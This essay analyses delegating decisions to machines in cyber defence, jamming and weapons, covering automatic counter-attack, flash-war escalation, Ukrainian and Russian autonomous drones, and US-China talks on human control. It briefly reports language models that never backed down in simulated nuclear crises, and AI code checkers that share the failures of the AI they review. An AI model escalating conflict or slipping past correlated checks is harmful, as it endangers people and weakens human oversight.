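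If a patch takes the average 45 minutes to produce, the decision budget for patching is the time left before attackers exploit the flaw. If they take a day, people have about 23 hours to review and install the fix, and if they take an hour, people have 15 minutes. If they take a minute, the attack comes before there is a patch to review, and the defender has to block or isolate instead. Speed is therefore a better argument for automatic blocking than for automatic patching. A particular network may also have more time than these figures suggest, because it is seldom the first one attacked.

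The competition tested whether machines could write patches, but not whether anyone should let them install patches on a working hospital or power network. Its scoring also penalised mistakes lightly. Zhang and colleagues report that a team lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were inaccurate, whereas an air defence that was wrong about half its targets would be intolerable. Three unscored rounds beforehand had also let the organisers and teams find and fix problems that would have caused failures in the final.

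A second AI could replace the human reviewer, but it might miss the same mistakes that the first one makes. Ghanem adapts a model from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the AI writing the code introduces a flaw, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task. The chance that a flaw gets through is:

average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both. Suppose b and t are both 2% on half the tasks and 18% on the other half. Each averages 10%, so if the errors were independent, a flaw would get through on 1% of tasks. The actual figure is 1.64%, because both machines fail more often on the same tasks. Two models trained on much the same code may share more errors than this, although Ghanem treats the wider claim that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together as a hypothesis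 that needs testing.

Ghanem thinks different models, fixed-rule checkers and mathematical proofs can restore some of the lost independence. People would still decide what the software should do, answer for the result and be able to stop the system.

### MonsterMind and automatic counter-attack

Blocking, isolation and patching all take place on the defender's own systems. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine about a programme called MonsterMind that would go further. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier on Security, 2014) quotes a description of the software, which would look for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block the attack from entering the country. Other programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

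The public evidence for this is thin because it comes from Snowden alone. In a separate article for Wired, Zetter (2014) called the details scant, described the system as still in development, and reported only that the NSA could use it for retaliatory strikes. The case illustrates what would change if a government delegated counter-attack to a machine, but it isn't evidence that any government has done so.

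A defender can block an attack without knowing who sent it, but needs to know before firing back. According to The Moscow Times (2014), Snowden objected that attackers can disguise an attack's origin and often route it through third countries. Suppose an attacker takes over a hospital's computer in another country and attacks from there. Blocking the traffic leaves the hospital's computer alone, but firing back may disable it while the attacker moves to another one.

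If the software identified the right source 95% of the time and answered 1,000 attacks a year, it would strike the wrong party about 50 times. Some of those parties' governments might take this for an American attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* mentions the danger of starting a war by accident.

The same distinction applies to missile defence. A ship can shoot down an incoming missile without knowing who launched it, but its crew has to know before striking back. Automatic blocking is therefore a reasonable comparison for automatic interception, but a poor one for automatic retaliation.

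### Jammers that use a library and jammers that learn

A jammer transmits radio signals that disrupt a radar or radio link. A conventional jammer carries a library of known radars, each with a countermeasure that engineers chose in advance. It measures an incoming signal, looks for a match and transmits the listed response. If nothing matches, it has no tailored response until engineers study the signal and add an entry. According to DARPA, this approach is less effective against newer digital radars, which can change their signals and behave in unfamiliar ways.

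A cognitive jammer devises its own response during the engagement. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) set out four steps:

1. Separate the unknown signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it.
2. Work out what threat the radar poses.
3. Create and transmit a countermeasure.
4. Watch how the radar behaves to judge whether the countermeasure worked.

If a radar keeps tracking an aircraft despite the jamming, a cognitive jammer can try something else. Karen Haigh, a specialist interviewed in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), considers learning from its own actions essential to a cognitive system. By contrast, she describes airport luggage scanners as applying a fixed model.

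Nobody could approve each technique a jammer tries against an incoming missile in the time available. Suppose a radar-guided missile is 40 km from an aircraft and flying at 1,000 metres per second, and the jammer needs half a second to try a technique and observe the result. The jammer can make 80 attempts before the missile arrives. If an officer took 8 seconds to approve each one, the jammer could make only four. An officer could still decide before the flight which frequencies the jammer must not jam.

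The contractor BAE Systems said that ARC had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, where the simulated radar reacts to the jamming. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Ups Funding for Autonomous Electronic Warfare Work* (2016) reports that DARPA then paid the company another $13.3 million to develop the system further. DARPA's *BLADE* describes a sister programme for radio communications, which aimed to replace slow laboratory work on countermeasures with a system that learned in the field. After flight tests, Lockheed Martin (2016) announced that this system could counter new threats "in minutes, not months", which is a large improvement but still too slow for an aircraft with 40 seconds left.

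The US Navy is developing Reactive Electronic Attack Measures (REAM) for its EA-18G Growler jamming aircraft. REAM has the same aim as ARC, though it may not build on DARPA's work. It uses machine learning against unknown and changing radars, according to Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025). In June 2025 the Navy ordered 30 kits and 22 spares of the unit that carries REAM, for $53.1 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy contracts with Boeing for EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) avionics upgrades* (2025). But Scott (2026), in *Boeing Contracted for Beowulf MFA Development and Integration*, reports that the Navy is paying for tests and integration until February 2029, so REAM is probably not yet in regular service.

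The Growler's new mid-band jamming pod saw combat in 2024, but Janes does not describe it as cognitive. Jammers that use libraries have a long operational record, while the public evidence for cognitive jammers comes mostly from tests and manufacturers.

### Cyber tools and jammers under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive, including its requirement for human judgement, does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". This exclusion covers both blocking an attack at home and counterattacking abroad. MonsterMind would therefore fall outside the directive, although the law of war and other rules might still restrict it.

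The directive still covers jammers that count as weapon systems, but it exempts them from senior review if they apply only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". Unlike the exemption for missile defences, this one does not require an operator to supervise the system.

### The reversibility test

The benefit of acting at once can be compared with the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real and D the damage that isolating the computer immediately would prevent. Let c be the cost per minute of isolating a computer by mistake, and T the number of minutes until someone reconnects it. Automatic isolation does less harm than waiting when:

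pD > (1 − p)cT

Suppose only 20% of alarms are real, and acting at once on a real one prevents $50,000 of damage. Isolating a laptop for an hour at $2 a minute costs $120, so doing it automatically is clearly worthwhile, and would be even if only about one alarm in 400 were real. Isolating a hospital's records server might cost $5,000 a minute, or $300,000 for the hour, so automatic isolation would be a bad idea. But if staff could reconnect the server within two minutes, a false alarm would cost at most $10,000, and automatic isolation would again do less harm than waiting.

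Automatically isolating computers from a network can be worthwhile even with frequent false alarms, because a wrongly isolated computer is easy to reconnect. Shooting down an airliner is irreversible, so automatic fire is tolerable only where false alarms are very rare. A gun that was right about only 20% of its targets would destroy four harmless objects for each hostile one, however quickly the crew noticed the errors. A long record of successful isolation therefore doesn't show that a weapon identifies targets accurately enough to fire by itself.

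The table compares the effects of four kinds of automatic action.

| | Blocking or isolation | Cyber counter-attack | Jamming | Firing at a missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Usually | Often not | The signal can stop at once, but its effects may last | No |
| Harm to people if wrong | Usually none, but serious in a hospital | Hard to predict | Usually none, but serious if an aircraft loses a signal it needs | Deaths aboard a misidentified aircraft |
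| Must the defender know who attacked? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Spread beyond the target | Services that depend on the computer | Other people's networks | Other users of the same frequencies | Debris and stray rounds |
| Feedback | Often quick, from users who lose access | Slow and uncertain | Quick, but an enemy can fake it | Quick, but too late to undo a hit |

Cyber defence does not always pass this test. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that its customers' computers installed automatically. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

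The company could quickly undo the update, but not its effects. Sending it to 1% of the machines first would have limited the crash to about 85,000 of them. Armed forces can also introduce new weapon software gradually, though even the first mistake with a weapon may be fatal.

Electronic defences can kill people too, even when they work. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, chaff from a British frigate probably diverted two Exocet missiles from the warships. The missiles hit the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor instead, killing twelve people.

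One lesson for weapons from delegation in these fields is to give machines the steps where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. A ship's computer can point a radar at a suspicious track, warn the crew or prepare an interceptor without approval, because the crew can reverse all of these. A launch is harder to reverse, although the crew can partly undo a mistaken one by aborting the interceptor in flight.

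A low-risk step can still lead to a lethal one. The Growler carries both jammers and missiles that home in on radars. If its software wrongly labels a civilian radar as hostile, jamming may interrupt the radar for a few seconds, but if the crew fires a missile because of the same label, it may kill the people working there. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring the labelling software into the review. Under the present directive, an officer who chose that radar as a target could be relying on software that received no senior review because it was only meant to control a jammer.

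## The claim that combat will outpace human thought

Jammers and network defences already act too fast for anyone to approve each step. Some writers on war expect whole wars to reach that pace, leaving people unable to follow the fighting, let alone direct it. If they are right, an officer's ability to veto one shot would matter little, because the decisions before and after it would also be automatic.

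### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, described this form of war in "On Hyperwar" for the US Naval Institute's magazine. According to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017), they imagined autonomous weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. Elsewhere Husain and Allen predict the "minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war has traditionally required.

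They rely on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. In hyperwar, a cycle through this loop takes almost no time. Allen also recommended such speed in a 2021 talk, summarised by the research company NSI, in which he urged American leaders to make moving through the loop quickly a critical part of their strategy.

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, reported a similar idea among some Chinese military thinkers. They expected a battlefield "singularity", after which human thought could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Official Chinese doctrine is less dramatic. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes "intelligentization", the military use of AI and related technologies, as the latest of three overlapping phases of modernization. An army can pursue intelligentization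 while keeping people in command.

The argument that these writers share can be set out in four steps.

1. Machines will shorten every step of a military decision.
2. The side that decides faster will win.
3. Each side will therefore remove people from its decisions, for fear that the other will do so first.
4. War as a whole will then be outside human control.

### When faster decisions help

Machines can probably shorten most military decisions, but that speeds up a war only where people were waiting for a decision. If decisions take a fraction f of the time between finding a target and hitting it, making them instant makes the whole process faster by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

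Suppose an army takes six hours to destroy an enemy headquarters. If it spends one hour making decisions and five moving a launcher and flying the missile, instant decisions would make the attack only 1.2 times as fast. If decisions take five of the six hours, making them instant would make the attack six times as fast.

The wars in Ukraine and the Gulf show that individual engagements can be fast while the war as a whole moves slowly. A Ukrainian gun crew may have six seconds to engage a jet-powered drone, yet Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, according to estimates based on the Institute for the Study of War's maps. After the opening wave of 2026, Iran's attacks on the Gulf states averaged one weapon every four to eight minutes, though the weapons often arrived in groups. Iran was still launching drones and missiles nine months after that war began. Weapons stocks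 and political leaders' choices probably explain this better than reaction times do.

Deciding faster often wins a duel. If two similar ships come within range of each other at the same moment, the first to fire accurately has a large advantage. But speed is less useful to a defender who cannot tell what to shoot at. Suppose two batteries each face 100 drones, 40 of them decoys, and each has 60 interceptors that never miss. The first battery fires at once without sorting the targets, so on average it destroys 36 real drones and lets 24 through. The second loses a tenth of its chances to fire while it picks out the decoys, but it destroys 54 real drones and lets six through. Sorting the targets destroys more real drones as long as the battery loses less than 40% of its chances to fire.

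### Why rivals might keep people in charge

Removing people gives a government a faster force, but that force may start a fight the government did not want. Michael Horowitz weighed both effects in *When Speed Kills* (2019). Speed could make a government fear a quick defeat and tempt it to strike first in a crisis. But commanders do not want weapons they cannot rely on, so the loss of control is also a reason for restraint. Horowitz also stresses that outsiders cannot easily see how autonomous a weapon is, because its autonomy depends on software. Each side may therefore assume the worst about the other.

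Uncertainty about whether a rival has automated can outweigh a country's fear of accidents. Suppose a country expects that being slower than an automated rival would do it ten times as much harm as accidents caused by its own automation. It gains by automating if it thinks the chance that its rival has done so is more than one in ten. Halving the harm from accidents lowers that threshold to one in twenty. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, call for safer and more explainable AI, which would prevent some accidents but also weaken a reason for keeping people in charge.

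The Soviet Union faced an extreme version of this choice. Its leaders feared that an American nuclear strike could kill them before they could respond, so they built a system to launch their missiles if that happened. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this "dead hand" as fast and automated. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a more mixed account, in which the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but, despite the great time pressure, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Those officers, however, would have had little information and almost nobody to consult.

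China's government also has reasons for caution. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), a short extract from a press article, the analyst Jacob Stokes judged that none of the Chinese military's lethal power appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". Many Chinese experts worried that AI was untrustworthy. That assessment is more than two years old, but Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, gives a more lasting reason for restraint: autonomous machines could threaten the Communist Party's grip on power. Concern about control could also favour autonomy, since a party that distrusts its junior officers might prefer a machine that follows orders exactly.

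### Flash war

Even if both sides automated most of their engagements, people could still control the wider war. USS Carney's officers had seconds to respond to some missiles, but American and British leaders didn't start bombing targets in Yemen until almost two months after the Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023. The wider war could escape human control only if fast engagements set off more fighting before leaders could react.

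In *Army of None*, Scharre explains how this might happen in what he calls a "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to American regulators, an investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate tied to the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. This increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

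At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Economists dispute how much of the crash the fund caused. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with using false orders to manipulate the market that day, and he pleaded guilty. An enemy could similarly send false signals to set off an opponent's weapons.

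The military version needs only two automatic forces that respond to each other. Suppose an incident begins with ten drones, and each side automatically answers the other's last launch with 20% more drones. If each response takes 2 seconds, there are 30 responses in the first minute, and the last one requires about 2,400 drones. In practice, one side would probably run out first. If each side instead waits for the other's drones to arrive, which takes five minutes, there are only 12 responses in an hour and the last requires about 89 drones, so leaders would have time to intervene.

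If each side responds with 20% fewer drones than it was attacked with, the exchange ends after 11 responses, however fast they are. Faster responses mean that more happens before a person can intervene, but whether the fighting grows depends on the rule each side follows when it responds. A defence that only intercepts incoming weapons is therefore much less likely to contribute to escalation than one that strikes back at whoever launched them, though it could still start an escalation by shooting down a crewed aircraft.

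### Circuit breakers between enemies

A circuit breaker is an automatic pause in trading, like the one that helped end the 2010 crash. A stock exchange can impose one because all its trades pass through its computers and its traders have to follow its rules. The exchange can also cancel trades afterwards, as American exchanges did with more than 20,000 after the crash.

Enemies have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can halt trading for everyone and cancel trades, and a ship that has been sunk cannot be restored. If one side stops firing, the other may use the pause to destroy it. Neither side can check that the other's software has stopped, and jamming may block a request for a pause.

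Each side can still build circuit breakers into its own forces. In the example of escalating launches, a rule that no response may exceed 100 drones without a human order would interrupt the exchange at the 13th response, after 26 seconds. An enemy that discovers the limit could exploit it by sending more drones than the defender is allowed to answer. This risk makes limits on interception harder to accept than limits on retaliation, because a ship that stops intercepting may be destroyed before anyone can give the order.

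Rivals can also agree on ways to prevent or contain incidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding with or provoking one another at sea. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House statement reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Such a channel cannot interrupt a one-minute exchange if officials need ten minutes to reach each other and establish what happened, but it might stop the two governments from responding with a larger attack the next day.

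### War games on speed and escalation

No flash war has happened, so much of the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes one run at the research organisation RAND about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The players changed how autonomous their systems were partly to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. The paper concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

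This supports Scharre's mechanism, though players handed over control partly to impress an opponent, which is a different motive from needing to react faster. One game can show that such an escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is, and Wong and colleagues recommended trying more scenarios.

CSIS found that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals was unlikely to affect how players perceived the risk of escalation. This is some evidence against the idea that falling behind in AI would by itself make leaders panic. But leaders can misjudge a risk, and CSIS also warned that attacking a rival's algorithms might blind the rival and trigger an automatic nuclear response.

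A RAND experiment with smaller battles suggests another reason to automate weapons. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in fights between American and Russian companies. Their rules included jamming, which can cut a remote vehicle off from its operator. An army might therefore automate even a slow vehicle whose operator has plenty of time to decide, so that it keeps working when the link fails.

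More recently, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. None of the models chose to back down completely, even under severe pressure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* praises the design but rejects the conclusion some commentators drew, that AI in military decision systems must create dangerous new paths to escalation. Payne's study mainly examines what models choose, so it provides little evidence about whether two forces would escalate because they react too quickly for people to stop them.

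### How defenders of the thesis can reply

Defenders of the hyperwar thesis can answer that it covers more than decisions about firing. Husain and Allen also expect machines to analyse sensor data and coordinate swarms. Software that also plans routes, orders supplies and prepares target lists could shorten many of the steps that now delay an attack. In the headquarters example, better planning might place the launcher within range beforehand and cut movement and flight from five hours to one. Decisions would then take half the total time, and making them instant would double the speed of the attack.

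They can also argue that speed need not reduce accuracy. A computer that sorts decoys better than a person would beat both batteries in the earlier example. This reply is strong where engineers have good data about the targets, but weaker against an enemy who keeps changing the decoys.

Finally, defenders of the thesis can say that it is about the future. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) summarises Scharre's view that war is heading towards a tipping point where its speed and complexity outpace people. The slow front in Ukraine cannot disprove that prediction, but without a date it is hard to test. Moyer complains in *On War and Hyperwar* that discussion of future war is too often full of "science fiction-inspired speculation".

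A weaker version of the thesis has better support. Allen and Husain's 2021 summary predicts that automation will minimise human control over "most decisions", and most decisions in a war could be small ones about tracks, routes and frequencies. Machines could make nearly all of these while people still decided whom to fight, what to attack and when to stop. How well people made those larger choices would depend on how much they understood of what the machines were doing.

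### What the United States and China said in November 2026

The American and Chinese governments have both said that people should stay in control, but they have written down very little about what that means. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account records no agreement on this and does not mention weapons or military decisions.

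Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke notes. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

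Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This narrower rule would let a Phalanx gun fire automatically at a missile, which a rule about any military decision might forbid unless the captain's earlier choice of automatic mode counts as involvement. The narrower rule would also permit most of what Husain and Allen predict, because a president could order an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

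Thorbecke calls Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". Xi and President Joe Biden set a firmer precedent in 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment at the time, and The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* also reports it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the wider agreement in writing.

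## Whether automatic defence will spread into automatic attack

Bessent's narrower rule would let machines choose the targets in an attack. Machines already choose targets in missile defence, and critics fear that the practice will spread to attack. The critics may mean that engineers will reuse defensive technology in attacking weapons, that governments will widen the permission they give to defences, or that people will get used to less control and stop objecting.

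The claims that automatic defence will spread into automatic attack through reused technology, wider permission and habit each need their own evidence. Reuse would show up as the same sensor or software in both defensive and offensive weapons, and wider permission would show up as changes in directives and treaties. Habit is the hardest to document, since it requires showing that people accepted an automatic attack partly because they had already accepted automatic defence.

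### A proposal to begin with defence

*Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper by an American officer for the US Naval War College, argued that the United States should develop autonomous weapons for defence first. Heins thought this would be "more politically palatable" and would produce technology that the country could later use in offensive weapons. For example, a drone swarm that guards an aircraft carrier's flight deck could disrupt flying on an enemy carrier with little reprogramming. Heins also expected commanders who had come to trust automatic defences to accept automatic attack more readily.

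Heins, then a major in the US Air Force, wrote the paper as a student to express personal views, so it is not evidence of Pentagon policy. The paper also recommends supporting an international ban on offensive use, while keeping the technology ready in case another country attacks with such weapons. The carrier example probably underestimates the work of adapting a defensive swarm for attack, because a swarm guarding its own ship can use the ship's radar, but one sent to an enemy carrier would have to find its targets with its own sensors.

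### Routes from defence to attack

The argument for automatic defence is that people have too little time to decide and that a late decision would do harm. Both conditions change as the weapon's use shifts from defence towards attack.

An army could automatically fire back at the spot where its radar estimates a rocket was launched. Suppose the launcher drives away three minutes after firing, the radar needs 30 seconds to locate it, and the return shot takes 60 seconds to arrive. An officer then has 90 seconds to decide, compared with 17 to 49 seconds for intercepting a short-range rocket. Ninety seconds may be long enough to check whether the launcher is parked beside a school. If the officer takes too long, the launcher may escape and fire again, but the defence can still try to intercept the next rocket.

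Automatic defence could spread from fixed sites to uncrewed platforms sent forward. A drone boat has as little time to stop a missile as a destroyer does, but it has no crew to save, and its owner chose to send it into danger. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* mentions Ukrainian Magura V7 sea drones that reportedly carry anti-aircraft missiles. There is no sign that they fire without an operator. If they did, a boat on its way to attack a port could shoot down the aircraft sent to stop it, and its owner could call this self-defence.

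Extending automatic defence from a local site to a region usually reduces the time pressure, because radars spread over the region detect a weapon earlier, but it increases the danger to other aircraft. A battery that fires automatically at targets up to 100 km away covers 400 times the area of an automatic gun with a 5 km range, so it puts 400 times as many aircraft at risk if air traffic is evenly spread. Boost-phase interceptors in orbit are an exception, because they would defend a whole country and still leave almost no time to decide whether to fire.

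An interceptor drone with a camera and a small computer has much of what a strike drone needs. Defence Blog reports that Ukraine tested an interceptor's autonomous guidance in combat, during electronic warfare. There is no public evidence that Ukraine has put the same seeker in a strike drone, and the software would need new training because a Shahed in the sky looks very different from a lorry under trees. There is much less time pressure in attack. A gun crew may have six seconds to stop a jet-powered Shahed, but a parked lorry or a fuel tank may stay in place for hours.

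The Harpy, a loitering weapon that hunts radars, did not grow out of automatic defence. Israel developed it in the late 1980s, only about a decade after the US Navy began to install Phalanx. An enemy crew can switch off its radar within a minute, so Harpy may have little time to strike once it detects a signal. But an attacker who waits usually loses only a chance to hit the radar, and the Harpy NG can keep searching for hours. The decision is more urgent if the radar is guiding a missile towards a friendly aircraft, but attacking the radar is then close to defence.

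### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent cases come from the war in Ukraine, though most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. People had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station and choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, according to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts quoted in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence for autonomy. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands, and investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the investigators could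 read the code and see what kinds of objects its developers had trained it to attack.

A missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need one either. The code is much better evidence, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. The reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

It is also debatable whether this drone selected its own target in the sense of the US directive. A person chose the gas station, and if the station's tanks count as a "specific target group", the drone might be only semi-autonomous. The deaths also don't show that the drone mistook people for tanks, because it crashed before reaching the station.

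Another Russian drone, the V2U, appears to have had more autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together.

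If that account is right, the drones did far more than pick a tank at a chosen gas station. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could conceivably have redirected the group in May. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat.

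Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that Russia began to enable AI control in V2U and new Molniya drones in 2026, and that V2Us attacked gas stations in Kharkiv that May.

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who lost his post as defence minister in July 2026, said a drone that chooses its targets without a radio link had taken part in strikes in occupied Crimea. Kramer (2026) reports in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the drone was not in mass production.

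An older test may have gone further. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to a summary of New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which treats the report as unconfirmed, places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and says the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

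### Practice before law

Neither country needed a new law or treaty before testing these drones. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue that what armed forces do with autonomous weapons can set norms before the law does. A norm, in their sense, is a shared idea of what is appropriate, and it need not be written down. Bode and Huelss (2017) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that studying only the law can miss how developing and using these weapons changes ideas about when and how to use force.

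The argument runs roughly as follows. Armed forces settle in practice how much human control is enough when they develop, test and use a weapon. Other forces adopt similar weapons and habits. When diplomats come to write a rule, a working standard already exists, and states that rely on it resist anything stricter. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) argues that air defences have already changed norms step by step in this way.

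Their 2017 article cites unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined agreed limits on the conduct of war. The Nuremberg tribunal's judgment of the German admiral Karl Dönitz supports them. The tribunal found that he had broken the rules on submarine warfare but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the US Navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

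For air defence the argument is fairly convincing, because governments did accept automatic fire without much debate. There is less evidence that this acceptance spread to attack. Heins is one example, since the paper cites Phalanx and American missile defences as an endorsement of autonomous weapons in general. Fedorov's case for autonomous weapons doesn't depend on the precedent of air defence. He wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible to save soldiers' lives, and in The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* (2026) he says that "only autonomous weapons" can provide the security the world needs.

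South Korea is a counterexample. It has guns on its border with North Korea that can reportedly kill people automatically, but Heins notes that it does not appear to use them that way regularly. If getting used to automation were enough, one would expect a country with such guns and a dangerous border to use them that way more often.

### Wider permission in American policy

The American rules have moved in the direction critics fear. Since 2023 the Pentagon's defensive exemption has also covered networked defences and systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". His example was a robot dog that carries supplies through enemy territory and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without its makers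 having needed senior approval, although the tanks would have people inside.

The wider exemption only removes a review, because the directive never banned automatic attack. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In Congress, the HALO Act would restore some of that review. Russia's drones also show that an army can automate attack without first widening an exemption for defence.

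### Why ship guns did not lead to automatic attack

Navies have used automatic guns to defend ships since Phalanx entered service in 1980. Automatic attack weapons have not spread in the same way, apart from Harpy and a few similar weapons. Anyone who predicts that they will spread rapidly has to explain why they did not do so in those four decades.

Part of the explanation is that an attacker usually chooses when to attack. An officer planning a strike on a fuel depot can study photographs for a day, and gains little from letting a machine choose the target in half a second. Commanders, who answer for the results, also dislike weapons they cannot predict. Even Heins, who wants commanders to give up some control, thinks they are right to be wary.

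Russia's mass-produced drones fit this pattern. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones, according to CSIS. Their basic software follows an object that an operator has already locked on to, and can keep following it if the radio link fails. Drones that choose their own targets are far fewer and more experimental.

But those four decades may also reflect a technical obstacle that is now disappearing. Phalanx picks its targets by motion, so it cannot pick out a parked lorry. Attacking most ground targets automatically requires software that recognises objects by their appearance, and for most of that period no such software was good enough or small enough to fit in a cheap weapon.

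The V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects in images, and Nvidia's minicomputer costs a few hundred dollars. Engineers can give the same drone a new type of target by training the software on new pictures. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own. The later V2Us and the code from Zaporizhzhia suggest that some now can, though they don't show how often the software is right.

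Low cost also weakens the objection to unpredictable weapons. CSIS puts the first Molniyas at about $300 each and a Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone, at about $50,000. With $500 of computing added to each Molniya, an army could buy about 62 of them for the price of one Lancet. If only one in ten hit the right target, the army would still get six hits. The commander might accept the other 56 failures if they fell far from friendly troops, but people living near the target would bear much of the risk. This may be why the reported tests in Zaporizhzhia, Kharkiv and Crimea were all in territory held by the other side.

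Some also argue that machine vision makes attacks safer. Some experts quoted by Kramer would even require AI in future weapons, because an artillery shell cannot be used to identify what it is about to hit. The argument is fair if an AI drone replaces a shell, but human control is safer if it replaces a drone whose pilot would have seen the student at the gas station and turned away.

### Jamming as a separate motive

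*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles. In Ukraine, jamming has been a more important reason than speed to automate attack, because a drone without a radio link gives the enemy no control signal to jam. The Institute for the Study of War describes machine vision as an adaptation for drones that lose contact with their operators through jamming before they reach the target.

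Let j be the chance that the link fails before the operator can choose a target, and h the chance that the drone hits the right target if the link holds. Let a be the chance that the drone finds and hits the right target by itself. An autonomous drone scores more correct hits when:

a > (1 − j)h

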